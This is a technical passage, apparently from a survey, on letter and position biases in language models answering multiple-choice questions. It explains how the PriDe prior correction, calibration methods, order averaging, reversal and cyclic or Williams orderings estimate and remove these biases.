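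A model's preference among identical options shows what it does when the content gives it no basis for choosing, and may have little effect on real questions. Retraining Laya on shuffled options cut its flip rate from 25.8% to 7.2%, but with identical options, the most favoured of twelve places still received 2.2 times the probability of the least favoured.

### Other symbols

Replacing A, B, C and D with other symbols can show whether a bias depends on particular tokens. Zheng and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo had an RStd of 5.5 on MMLU with plain letters, 3.8 with numbers and 8.1 with letters in brackets. *Option Symbol Matters* (Yang, Jian and Li, 2025) reports that changing only the symbols, for example from letters to Roman numerals, moves accuracy by about ten percentage points. A change in accuracy is not itself evidence of a preference for one symbol, because a model may simply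 be worse at linking Roman numerals to the options.

Rare symbols do not solve the problem either. Alzahrani and colleagues tried a set of common signs, such as $ and &, and a set of rare characters with no natural order. Accuracy fell for every model, and RStd rose for most.

In some models, the bias persists without the usual answer letters. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* replaced them with Cyrillic letters or digits, and an aversion to the first option stayed essentially the same, so the token "A" cannot be the cause. The aversion could be to the first place in the list or to the first label of any series, and only scrambling the labels could distinguish the two.

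### Where the preferences come from

Models may prefer certain letters because those letters are common in ordinary text. "A" often begins an English sentence, and "I" even more often. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), small models favoured A in survey questions, and when the label "I" replaced "B", they favoured I instead. When the labels were letters of similar frequency, the letter preference weakened somewhat, but the preference for a place in the list grew considerably, perhaps because a strong letter preference had been masking it.

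Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because models that learned from similar text favour different letters. In the answer-moving test by Alzahrani and colleagues, Llama-2-7B did best with the correct answers at A, and the larger Llama-2-13B did best with them at C. The chat version of Llama-2-7B, which is the same model with further training, did best at B, so such training can evidently move the preference.

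*Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) proposes instead that a model may recognise the correct content but link it only weakly to its letter, and then produce a letter it favours. This would explain why the bias depends so much on the form of the answer, since a model that writes out the option's text doesn't need the link.

*Anchored Answers* (2024) traced the preference for the letter A in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to particular vectors in its feed-forward layers and to attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens affect the current one. Most of these heads are near the end of the network, and in one example two of them gave more weight to "A" than to the correct "B". Yang and colleagues also found a small group of attention heads responsible for the effect of symbols in newer models, and the most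 influential of these tended to attend only to the symbols. *UniBias* (2024) describes two biases inside a model, one for the letter A and one for a place in the list, which add up because A usually comes first.

Preferences for a place may have other sources. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), networks trained on artificial sequences acquired a bias toward the beginning, middle or end when the training data had the same bias, and repeated attention itself tends to favour earlier tokens. Those experiments tested positions in a sequence, so applying them to option lists is speculative. The results with Laya's parallel layout are more direct evidence, since changing the position numbers and the attention between options removed nearly all of the place preference.

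The prompt can also introduce a preference. Including five worked examples widened the placement range for both the small Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-V3.2, where it rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points. Li and colleagues point out that the correct answers in such examples may be unevenly spread across the letters.

With so many possible causes, the 2023 finding about letters may not hold for every model. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) found differences even among three judge models of similar strength. An answer's place mattered more than its symbol for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which tended to choose the later answer, while the symbol mattered more for GPT-4o.

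### When the two need separating

For many purposes, a combined estimate of the letter and place preferences is enough. If every prompt lists the letters in their usual order, only the sums *a*<sub>A</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>B</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> and so on affect the probabilities, and removing the sums removes both preferences. PriDe, the correction method of Zheng and colleagues, relies on this and estimates one prior for both. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions about scientific papers chose D, which was also the last option, too often. Voting over reordered lists changed four test answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, without requiring anyone to know whether the letter or the place caused the bias. The test had only 50 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

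The two preferences must be separated if the labels change between measuring the preference and using the estimate. A prior measured with the letters A to D may not fit a prompt with numbers or bracketed letters, as the RStd values for gpt-3.5-turbo suggest. Separating them also matters when repairing a model, because a new layout or training on shuffled options may remove the preference for a place but not the preference for a letter.

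A preference for an identifier is easiest to miss when the identifier always belongs to the same content, as when a decision model chooses between actions with fixed names. Reordering whole options averages out the place term *b*<sub>j</sub>, but the term *a*<sub>l</sub> stays with the content and can't be distinguished from evidence for it. With the parallel layout, Laya's flip rate was only 0.5%, so it would have passed any test based on reordering, but it still favoured some letters when the options were identical. Detecting such a preference requires giving the same content a different name.

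## Estimating the letter prior and dividing it out

PriDe, the correction method of Zheng and colleagues, estimates the letter prior from a small number of questions with reordered options, then divides it out of the answer probabilities for the remaining questions. The estimated prior also includes any preference for an option's position.

### The factorization

Suppose a model answers a question with K options in an order π, and let *c*<sub>π</sub>(*k*) be the content beside letter *k* in that order. The factorization is the assumption that

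$$p_\pi(k) = \frac{\ell(k)\; b(c_\pi(k))}{Z_\pi}$$

Here *ℓ*(*k*) is the letter prior and *b*(*c*) is the content distribution, and each sums to one. *Z*<sub>π</sub> is the sum of the K products under the order π, and dividing by it makes the letter probabilities sum to one. Adding to a logit multiplies the probability before rescaling, so this is equivalent to the additive rule for logits with the letter and place terms merged.

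The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that the content distribution does not depend on the order of the options, so "heat" must outweigh "light" by the same factor whichever comes first. The second is that the letter prior does not depend on which option each letter holds, so a model cannot favor A more when A holds a long option than when A holds a short one. Both are approximations that real models can violate. Zheng and colleagues let the prior differ between questions at this stage, and the derivation below needs only one question.

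### Why averaging logarithms separates letter from content

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\pi(k) = \log \ell(k) + \log b(c_\pi(k)) - \log Z_\pi$$

Ask the question in all K cyclic orders, keep one letter *k* in view, and average both sides over the orders. The term log *ℓ*(*k*) is the same in every order, so averaging leaves it alone. Each content visits letter *k* exactly once, so the average of the content term is the mean of log *b*(*c*) over all the contents, which is the same number for every letter. The average of log *Z*<sub>π</sub> does not depend on the letter either. Hence

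$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_\pi \log p_\pi(k) = \log \ell(k) + \text{constant}$$

A softmax over the letters cancels the constant and returns the letter prior exactly.

To get the content distribution, follow one content through the orders instead. Let *k*<sub>π</sub>(*c*) be the letter beside content *c* in order π. The content visits every letter once, so now the letter terms average to a constant:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_\pi \log p_\pi(k_\pi(c)) = \log b(c) + \text{constant}$$

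A softmax over the contents returns *b*(*c*). The same K sets of probabilities therefore give both distributions, one when grouped by letter and the other when grouped by content. Neither calculation uses the correct answer. The proof holds for any balanced set of orders, but it fails for an incomplete set because some contents then count more towards one letter than towards another.

*AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same proof for the content distribution. The AnyJev system reads decisions from ordinary language models by averaging log probabilities over all rotations of the option list.

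### An example with two options

Suppose a question has answer contents *x* and *y* with a content distribution of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model's letter prior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The factorization then determines the model's output for each order of the answers.

| Order | Products before rescaling | Sum | Probability on A | Probability on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* at A, *y* at B | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.903 | 0.097 |
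| *y* at A, *x* at B | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.368 | 0.632 |

The model's confidence in *x* is 0.903 in one order and 0.632 in the other. Averaging the logarithms of each answer's confidences across the two orders and applying a softmax is the same as taking each answer's geometric mean and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The geometric mean is √(0.903 × 0.632) = 0.755 for *x* and √(0.097 × 0.368) = 0.189 for *y*. Dividing each by their sum, 0.944, gives 0.8 and 0.2.

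For each letter, the geometric mean of its two probabilities is √(0.903 × 0.368) = 0.577 for A and √(0.097 × 0.632) = 0.247 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 0.824, gives the prior, which is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Once the prior is known, one order of the options is enough to remove it. Dividing 0.903 by 0.7 and 0.097 by 0.3 gives 1.290 and 0.323, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1.

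The example illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence for the factorization, because with two options we can find a letter prior and a content distribution that fit any pair of readings exactly.

### Geometric and arithmetic means

The ordinary average of 0.903 and 0.632 is 0.767, which is not the content probability. The two fractions have different denominators, 0.62 in one order and 0.38 in the other, so the prior does not cancel. Averaging the logarithms instead turns each denominator into a term that both contents share, and the softmax removes it.

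The error is small here, but it grows with the strength of the letter preference. If the prior were 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, the two readings for *x* would be 0.997 and 0.039. Their arithmetic mean is 0.518, while the geometric mean is still 0.8. With two options, the factorization implies that the arithmetic mean is always at least as close to 0.5 as the true content probability is, and that it approaches 0.5 as the letter prior gets stronger.

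Zheng and colleagues used the arithmetic mean for their order-averaging baseline, which would not recover what they call the "true belief about the option content" even if the factorization held exactly. The arithmetic mean usually picks the same answer, so accuracy is little affected, but anyone who uses the result as a confidence should average log probabilities instead.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to probabilities near zero. When sampled answers stand in for gpt-3.5-turbo's probabilities, a letter that never appears in 100 samples gets a probability of zero, which makes the whole geometric mean zero. A small amount therefore has to be added to every count first, and the result depends somewhat on that amount.

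### PriDe step by step

PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", applies the derivation to a whole set of questions as follows.

1. Draw a small random share of the questions, such as 5%. The correct answers are not needed.
2. Ask each of these questions in all K cyclic orders. Average the log probabilities by letter and apply a softmax, which gives one estimated prior per question.
3. Answer these questions by averaging the probabilities of each content over the orders, since the model has already seen them in every order.
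4. Average the estimated priors into a single global prior.
5. Ask each remaining question once, in its default order. Divide each letter probability by the global prior for that letter, rescale, and take the largest.

With four options, running 5% of the questions in all four rotations and the rest once takes an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 passes through the model per question, compared with 4 for running every question in every rotation and 24 for running every question in every possible order.

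Steps 4 and 5 assume that one prior fits every question, which the derivation did not require. If that assumption is wrong, the correction can introduce as much error as the bias. Suppose a model favours A by 0.7 to 0.3 on average but has no letter preference on one particular question, where it correctly gives the content at A a probability of 0.8. Dividing by the global prior and renormalizing turns that 0.8 into 0.63.

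### Results on 20 models

Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe on 20 models, using MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA. The table gives average changes from the uncorrected results on the two smaller benchmarks, in percentage points. The percentages in the first column are the shares of questions used to estimate the prior.

| Method | ARC: passes | ARC: RStd | ARC: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: passes | CommonsenseQA: RStd | CommonsenseQA: accuracy |
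|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 | 1.2 | −6.9 | +1.7 |
| PriDe, 40% | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 | 2.6 | −8.9 | +4.0 |
| PriDe, 80% | 3.4 | −8.5 | +4.9 | 4.2 | −10.7 | +6.6 |
| Order averaging throughout | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 | 5 | −11.2 | +7.9 |

With 5% of the questions used for estimation, PriDe achieved about two thirds of order averaging's reduction in RStd on ARC, and slightly less on CommonsenseQA, with a small fraction of the extra computation. Accuracy rises with the share of estimation questions mainly because PriDe answers those questions by order averaging. On MMLU, order averaging gained 4.9 points and PriDe at 5% gained 1.2. About a quarter of a point of that 1.2 comes from the estimation questions, so dividing out the prior gained only about one point on the other questions. The same calculation gives about one point on ARC and 1.4 on CommonsenseQA. Dividing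 out the prior makes accuracy more even across letters, but most of the accuracy gain comes from combining several prompts.

Results for individual models varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, PriDe at 5% cut the RStd of llama-2-7B from 23.0 to 5.5 and raised its accuracy from 35.8% to 40.2%. RStd fell from 5.5 to 2.8 for gpt-3.5-turbo, but only from 12.8 to 9.0 for llama-2-chat-70B. For llama-2-70B, which started with little bias, it rose from 4.1 to 5.7 on MMLU and from 2.3 to 5.2 on ARC.

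Some of the remaining RStd on MMLU is not bias. Order averaging gives the same answer whichever rotation a question starts from, so the RStd values of 1.1 to 6.1 that it left across the 20 models must come mostly from differences between the questions.

With five worked examples in the prompt, the letter bias was smaller and removing it helped less. In this setting, PriDe at 5% raised MMLU accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, and it increased RStd for a few models whose RStd was already low.

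### How stable the prior is

The method depends on a small sample giving a reliable prior. Zheng and colleagues estimated each model's MMLU prior from 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the questions and got similar results each time. Even 2% of MMLU is nearly 300 questions, but 5% of ARC is only about 60.

The estimated priors usually tracked the letters at which each model was most accurate, which is some evidence that both reflect the same preference. The correlation was only moderate for a few models, including llama-2-7B, and in other cases the letters came in the same order but the size of the preference differed. Zheng and colleagues suspect poor calibration, since the estimated prior is computed from probabilities and accuracy from counts of correct answers.

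They also estimated a prior in one domain and applied it in another, using four groups of MMLU subjects and ARC. The transferred priors still reduced the bias. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the domains were far apart, as when a prior from science and engineering or from the humanities was applied to ARC's school questions. Transfer was a little worse with worked examples in the prompt, probably because the examples differed between domains and introduced different letter biases.

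### Which answers changed

Dividing by the prior moves the choice from letter *k* to letter *m* only when the ratio of their probabilities is smaller than the ratio of their priors. With two options and a prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, an answer of A changes to B only if A's probability was below 0.7.

The changes that Zheng and colleagues recorded on MMLU fit this. The table covers four of the models and uses a prior estimated from 5% of the questions. The remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another.

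| Model | Answers changed | Mean top probability, all questions | Mean top probability, changed answers | Changes from wrong to right | Changes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 11.8% | 0.497 | 0.313 | 31.4% | 25.2% |
| llama-2-70B | 9.7% | 0.612 | 0.345 | 31.8% | 30.3% |
| llama-2-chat-70B | 5.5% | 0.810 | 0.496 | 42.3% | 28.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4.0% | 0.860 | 0.463 | 40.8% | 34.5% |

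The model had been unsure about the answers that changed, and the new answer was usually its former second choice. For gpt-3.5-turbo, about 95% of the changes were to the second choice.

Most of the changes cancelled out. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the gains exceeded the losses by only about 0.25% of all questions. This is expected if the model was nearly guessing on the questions where the prior determined its answer. Removing the bias there replaces one near-guess with another, which makes the treatment of letters fairer more than it improves accuracy.

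Order averaging was less selective. It changed 15.1% of gpt-3.5-turbo's answers, including some the model had given with high confidence, and flattened the probabilities considerably.

### Prompts without content

Dividing out a preference is an older idea than PriDe. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on tasks such as labelling film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". They put two labelled reviews in the prompt, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model should have split its probability evenly between the labels, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They took the probabilities for "N/A" as the model's preference in that prompt, and divided each label's probability for a real review by that label's probability for "N/A".

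The correction takes one extra pass per prompt. The experiments used three and averaged the results for "N/A", an empty string and a mask token. The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% when sorting news articles into four topics without worked examples.

The multiple-choice equivalent is to put the same filler text beside every letter, as the identical-options probe did to measure the letter preferences of the decision model Laya. The estimator assumes that a prompt without content triggers the same letter preference as a real question, and that the filler suggests no answer.

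The second assumption is harder to meet than it looks. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested the method on QNLI, a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Dividing by the "N/A" estimate cut the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of Google's PaLM 2, from 81.2% to 56.9%. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the two texts matched, and the model leaned towards saying that the sentence answered the question. Using random words instead still cut accuracy to 65.6%.

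In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks and found that content-free correction brought little or no gain in accuracy. In models trained to follow instructions, it often made the bias substantially worse. Correcting with random words from the task's own texts worked better when the prompt had few examples, but mostly failed in instruction-trained models when it had eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suggest that such models rarely see nonsense during training, so their behaviour on it is a poor guide to their bias. Only 18 of the tasks had interchangeable labels such as A, B, C and D. The rest used labels with meanings, such as "yes" and "no", so the size of the effect on letters may differ.

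Zhao and colleagues divide each probability by the estimated preference and then apply a softmax to the ratios, instead of rescaling them to sum to 1. This doesn't affect accuracy, which was their concern, because the most probable answer stays the same, but it does change the confidence. In the two-option example, rescaling the ratios 1.290 and 0.323 gives the first option a confidence of 0.8, while a softmax gives it 0.72.

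### Averages over real questions

Another way to estimate the prior is to average the model's output over a batch of ordinary questions, each asked once. Zhou and colleagues average each label's log-probability over the batch and subtract that average from the label's log-probability on each question, which is equivalent to dividing out a geometric mean. The method requires no extra model passes or correct answers, and about ten questions gave most of the benefit. Over 13 language tasks with one worked example per label, it raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S from 66.2% to 74.4% and of the larger PaLM 2-L from 75.2% to 81.1%.

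Under the factorization, averaging log *p*(*k*) over many questions in their original orders gives log *ℓ*(*k*) plus the average of log *b* for the contents at letter *k*. The second term is the same for every letter only if plausible contents are spread evenly over the letters. PriDe guarantees this by rotating the options, whereas a batch average relies on the questions already being balanced. If the answer key favours C, the batch average includes some real evidence for C, and dividing by it penalises C on every question.

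Shuffling the options in an exam spreads the correct answers roughly evenly across the letters, so a high average probability for one letter suggests bias. This is harder in decision systems, which list the same actions in the same order for every case. If most damaged parcels deserve a refund and "refund" is always option A, a high average for A is mostly correct. AnyJev estimates the letter prior from batch averages, keeping a separate running average for each question and option layout. Zhang and colleagues state that this lowers accuracy when the true answers are very unevenly distributed.

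Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a simpler batch estimate, the arithmetic mean of the letter probabilities. Both methods used 5% of each benchmark's questions in all rotations. The batch estimate did slightly better. On benchmarks with at least three options, it reduced the average placement range from 16.7 points to 8.2, while PriDe reduced it to 9.6. In theory, PriDe should do better. In the two-option example, the arithmetic mean is 0.636 for A and 0.364 for B, which understates the prior of 0.7 for A. Dividing by it would leave confidences in *x* of 0.842 and 0.750 in the two orders, so about a third of the original gap would remain.

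One possible reason is that the two estimates weight questions differently. When a model is sure of an answer, its letter probabilities average out to nearly even over the rotations, so the direction of the arithmetic mean depends mostly on close questions, which are also the ones where a prior can change the answer. The geometric mean gives full weight to confident questions, where it depends on tiny probabilities for the wrong options. The difference in weighting would not matter if the factorization held exactly, so the result is a hint that the factorization is only approximate.

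Ok and colleagues also checked that the estimated prior carries information about particular letters. Dividing by PriDe's prior raised accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while dividing by the same numbers assigned to the wrong letters lowered it by 0.58 points.

### Correcting by less than the full amount

Because every estimate of the prior has errors, several researchers divide by only part of it, raising it to a power α between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). AnyJev uses 0.75, which Zhang and colleagues chose by comparing results with correct answers on 230 combinations of models and questions. Zhou and colleagues used labelled examples to find the best strength for each task, which raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy by another point. In Ok and colleagues' tests, half strength raised accuracy by 0.40 points, compared with 0.47 at full strength, but reduced the skew less.

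A partial correction is a reasonable hedge when choosing answers, but it is harder to justify when computing a confidence, because under the factorization the full correction recovers the content distribution.

### What each estimate needs and when to repeat it

Reif and Schwartz proposed an estimator for prompts that already contain worked examples, which needs no nonsense inputs or extra data. They remove one example, ask the model to answer it with the others still in the prompt, and repeat this for each example. They average the probabilities over the examples that share a correct label, then average across labels, so that an uneven mix of labels does not distort the estimate. With 8 or 16 examples, this clearly outperformed both content-free methods in accuracy and bias, though considerable bias remained.

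| Estimator | Extra passes | Correct answers | What it assumes about its inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe | K − 1 for each sampled question | Not needed | The sampled questions have the same prior as the rest |
| Content-free prompt, Zhao and colleagues | One to three per prompt | Not needed | The filler favours no answer and triggers the usual preference |
| Batch average, Zhou and colleagues | None | Not needed | Plausible answers are spread evenly over the letters |
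| Worked examples, Reif and Schwartz | One for each example | Needed for the examples | The examples resemble the real questions |

PriDe's assumption is the easiest to defend for letter probabilities on exam questions, because the method uses real questions and balances the option contents across letters by design. The batch average is a good substitute when the options have been shuffled.

An estimate applies only to the model and form of prompt used to make it. Zhao and colleagues re-estimate the preference whenever the examples, their order or the format change, since each of these shifts it. Letter preferences also shift. Llama-30B tended to avoid C without examples but leaned towards C with five, so a prior estimated in one setting would have adjusted the other in the wrong direction. A new estimate is also needed after further training, or when the option symbols or the number of options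 change. Zheng and colleagues advise making one whenever the subject of the questions is about to change.

The running average that Zhou and colleagues describe updates with each batch but gives every batch equal weight. After a thousand batches, a new one counts for only about a thousandth of the estimate, so the estimate would take a long time to follow a sudden change. The average should therefore restart whenever the prompt changes.

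Repeating PriDe takes little extra compute for short option lists, but more for long ones. With 20 options, estimating the prior from 5% of the questions takes an average of 1.95 passes per question, compared with one pass without correction. For long lists, sampling a fixed number of questions makes more sense than sampling a fixed percentage, because the precision of the average depends on how many questions are sampled and hardly at all on how many remain.

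## Choosing the orders in which to ask the question

Order averaging means asking each question with its answer options in several orders and combining the probabilities by option content. The choice of orders determines how many model passes each question needs and which order effects disappear. The table compares four common designs by number of passes per question.

| Design | 4 options | 10 options | 20 options | Letters each content visits |
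|---|---|---|---|---|
| All K! orders | 24 | 3,628,800 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | Every letter equally often |
| K cyclic orders | 4 | 10 | 20 | Every letter once |
| An order and its reversal | 2 | 2 | 2 | Two letters, or the middle one twice |
| A few random orders | Any number | Any number | Any number | Depends on the draw |

Asking the question in every order is practical with three or four options but infeasible with ten. A random sample of orders can be as small as one likes, but it balances the letters only on average. If four orders of four options are drawn independently, a given answer has only a 9% chance of appearing under all four letters.

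### What an order and its reversal cancel

The cheapest balanced-looking design asks the question twice, the second time with the contents reversed. Wei and colleagues, who introduced it, multiply each content's two probabilities and choose the content with the largest product. Multiplying probabilities means adding logarithms, so the algebra of the factorization applies. Number the letters from 1 to K and write *a*<sub>k</sub> for the logarithm of the letter prior at letter *k*. Reversal moves the content at letter *k* to letter K + 1 − *k*, so half the sum of its two log probabilities is

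$$\log b(c) + \frac{a_k + a_{K+1-k}}{2} + \text{constant}$$

With four options, an answer that starts at A gets the average of the preferences for A and D, and an answer that starts at B gets the average for B and C. The table shows this for three invented preferences, expressed as amounts added to the logits.

| Preference | At A, B, C, D | What remains after averaging, by starting letter |
|---|---|---|
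| Steady drift from A to D | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Outer letters over inner ones | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| A alone | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Reversal removes the steady drift but does not reduce a preference for the outer letters. With such a preference, four equally good contents would get 0.44, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.44 instead of 0.25 each. Reversal also turns a preference for A alone into a weaker preference for both ends of the list.

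A different pair of orders would leave a different part of the letter bias. If the second order rotates the list by two places, each answer appears under either A and C or B and D. This cancels the preference for outer letters but leaves part of the steady drift across the letters. No two orders can balance all four letters, because each answer appears under only two of them.

Ok and colleagues checked the algebra by adding known preferences to the stored logits of their models on MMLU questions. Adding a front-to-back preference did not change any of the answers obtained with reversal, but reversal left an added preference for outer letters almost intact. The models' own preferences mix the two kinds, and on four-option tests the part that remained after reversal had on average about half the standard deviation of the whole preference.

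Reversing the option order still has an effect that dividing out a prior does not. The table shows the same study's results on benchmarks with at least three options. The flip rate and skew columns give typical relative changes, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

| Method | Flip rate | Positional skew | Placement range (16.7 uncorrected) | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions wrong in every order |
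|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe | No change | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and reversal | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order and reversal | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The two methods complement each other, as the algebra suggests, because PriDe can remove the preference for outer letters that reversal leaves. The last column shows that a low flip rate does not guarantee correct answers, since many questions that stopped flipping after averaging settled on a wrong answer. In about nine out of ten of these cases, that answer was already the model's most frequent choice across the orders.

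### A full set of rotations

Using all K cyclic orders cancels any letter prior, because each answer appears once under each letter. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) measured what each additional order contributes. The study gave 1,200 four-option questions from four benchmarks to two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and averaged each answer's probabilities over one to four cyclic orders. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 49.4% with one order to 54.8% with four, and the larger model's from 67.4% to 71.2%. Most of the gain came from the second order, which added 3.5 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger.

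Averaging helped most where the letter preference was strongest. When Khan and colleagues rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B to 4 bits, which saves memory but damages a model this small, the model answered A 78% of the time. Averaging over four rotations raised its accuracy from 35.1% with one order to 47.8%.

AnyJev combines rotation with a prior correction. In the formula that later work uses for its readout, each letter probability is divided by an estimated prior before the logarithms are averaged:

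$$q(c) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_\pi \log \frac{p_\pi(k_\pi(c))}{\hat\ell_\pi(k_\pi(c))^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here *ℓ̂*<sub>π</sub> is the prior estimated for the rotation π, and α is the strength of the correction. If the estimate is the same in every rotation, the division has no effect, because each content appears under every letter and so every content's score falls by the same amount. The prior matters only when its estimate differs between rotations, and then it can add an error as easily as remove one. Zhang and colleagues found that adding the prior to rotation raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 75.2% on a test with 20 kinds of bank enquiry. On a mixed set of 46,320 decisions, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 68.0% to 65.0%. With a complete set of rotations, the prior is best left out unless labelled questions show that it helps.

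The probabilities from the rotations can also be averaged directly, without logarithms. *BayesBench* (2026), which asks five-option questions in five rotations instead of all 120 orders, proves that this average is exact if each position adds a fixed amount to the probability. A fixed addition cannot hold near zero or one because it would push probabilities out of range, so the multiplicative assumption behind the logarithms is more plausible.

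### Cyclic classes

Rotating a list moves every option but hardly changes each option's neighbours. In the list *x*, *y*, *z*, *y* comes directly after *x*, and it still does in the rotation *z*, *x*, *y*. Only *y*, *z*, *x* separates them, and no rotation puts *y* directly after *z*.

The K! orders of a list of K options therefore fall into (K − 1)! groups of K, called cyclic classes, each containing one order and its rotations. A list of two options has one class, three options have two, four have six and ten have 362,880. An average over the cyclic orders uses only one class.

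The choice of class makes no difference if the factorization holds, but it can if the model reacts to which options are next to each other. Suppose three contents *x*, *y* and *z* are equally good and the model has no letter prior, but *y* gains 1.5 in log score whenever it directly follows *x*, perhaps because it looks better right after a similar but vaguer option. The gain raises the probability of *y* from 0.33 to *e*<sup>1.5</sup>/(*e*<sup>1.5</sup> + 2) = 0.69.

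| Class | Orders | Probability of *y* in each order | Average gain in log score | Probability of *y* after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | *xyz*, *yzx*, *zxy* | 0.69, 0.33, 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Second | *xzy*, *zyx*, *yxz* | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last column is the rescaled geometric mean, so the first class gives *e*/(*e* + 2) = 0.58. Each class is balanced over letters and places, yet one makes *y* the clear winner and the other gives a three-way tie. All six orders together have an average gain of 0.5 and give *y* a probability of 0.45. That figure doesn't depend on a choice of orders, but it still differs from the content probability of 0.33. Averaging over every order spreads an interaction (an effect of order that depends on which content is where) evenly over the orders but does not remove it.

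Such effects are likely because a language model reads the options in sequence, so each option can influence how the model processes the later ones. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this in Qwen2.5-7B by hiding the options from one another inside the network. On a question with 18 options, accuracy fell from 63.3% with rotations to 9.2%, close to the 5.6% expected from guessing. The model had evidently been comparing the options as it read them, and interactions can arise from this comparison.

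A better choice of K orders can balance the neighbours too. The statistician Williams devised such sets for experiments in which one treatment might affect the next. According to *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017), K orders are enough when K is even, and 2K when K is odd. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) applies these designs to language models that grade several items in one prompt. For four options, one set is *wxzy*, *xywz*, *yzxw* and *zwyx*. Each option takes each place once and directly follows each other option once. In the cyclic orders of *wxyz*, *x* comes directly before *y* in three of the four orders.

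The Williams set takes four passes, as the cyclic orders do. It consists of two orders and their reversals, so anyone who has already run an order and its reversal needs only two more passes to complete it. It balances immediate neighbours but no other interactions, such as an effect of options two places earlier.

### How often the class changes the answer

Rotating a list of three or more options never produces its reversal. A simple test of the factorization is therefore to average the log probabilities over all rotations of a list, do the same for the reversed list, and compare the two averages. If the factorization held, they would agree exactly.

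Zhang and colleagues ran this test on eleven models, with 300 questions from each of two tasks with 20 options. Before averaging, reversing the list changed 32.8% of answers on the task about bank enquiries and 33.4% on the task that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. After averaging over all 20 rotations, reversing the list still changed 13.8% and 18.3%, respectively. On a task with two options, averaging reduced the share of changed answers from 18.0% to zero, as expected, because the two possible orders belong to the same class.

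Khan and colleagues made the same comparison with four options. Reversing the order of the options changed the chosen content in 41.6% of cases for Qwen3-0.6B and 27.7% for Qwen3-1.7B. After averaging over four rotations of each order, these figures fell to 19.3% and 15.3%. The averages used plain probabilities, which do not remove a letter prior exactly, so the averaging method may account for a little of the remaining disagreement. Averaging the logarithms instead left fewer changes in all eight settings where the model still worked. For the 4-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B, it left changes in 27.1% of cases instead of 31.0%, so most of the disagreement remained.

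The problem grows with the length of the list. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) shortened the lists in the same two 20-option tasks and tested how a random shuffle affected Qwen3-8B's answers. On bank enquiries, the share of answers that the shuffle changed even after cyclic averaging rose from 0.3% with two options to 10.3% with 20. The 0.3% is one question in 300 and must be a numerical accident, since with two options the averages before and after the shuffle use the same two prompts.

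The widest range comes from *IJev* (Zhang, 2026, a different Zhang from the one who led AnyJev), which covers five models with up to 8 billion parameters and five benchmarks. One shuffle changed 7.9% to 59.7% of the raw answers, depending on the model and benchmark. After one prior-corrected cyclic average, a shuffle still changed 1.4% to 39.4%. The lowest figure was for Qwen3-8B on a benchmark with three to six options, and the highest was for Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten. For most models, one cyclic average roughly halved the mean share of answers changed across the benchmarks.

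Reordering the options changes close calls most often, as it did in the data from Ok and colleagues. To judge how certain the model was, Huang and colleagues scored each option separately by asking the model whether it was the right answer. Shuffling 20 options changed more than a third of the answers obtained from a single order when the best option's share of the total score was below 0.8, and 7% when it was at least 0.999.

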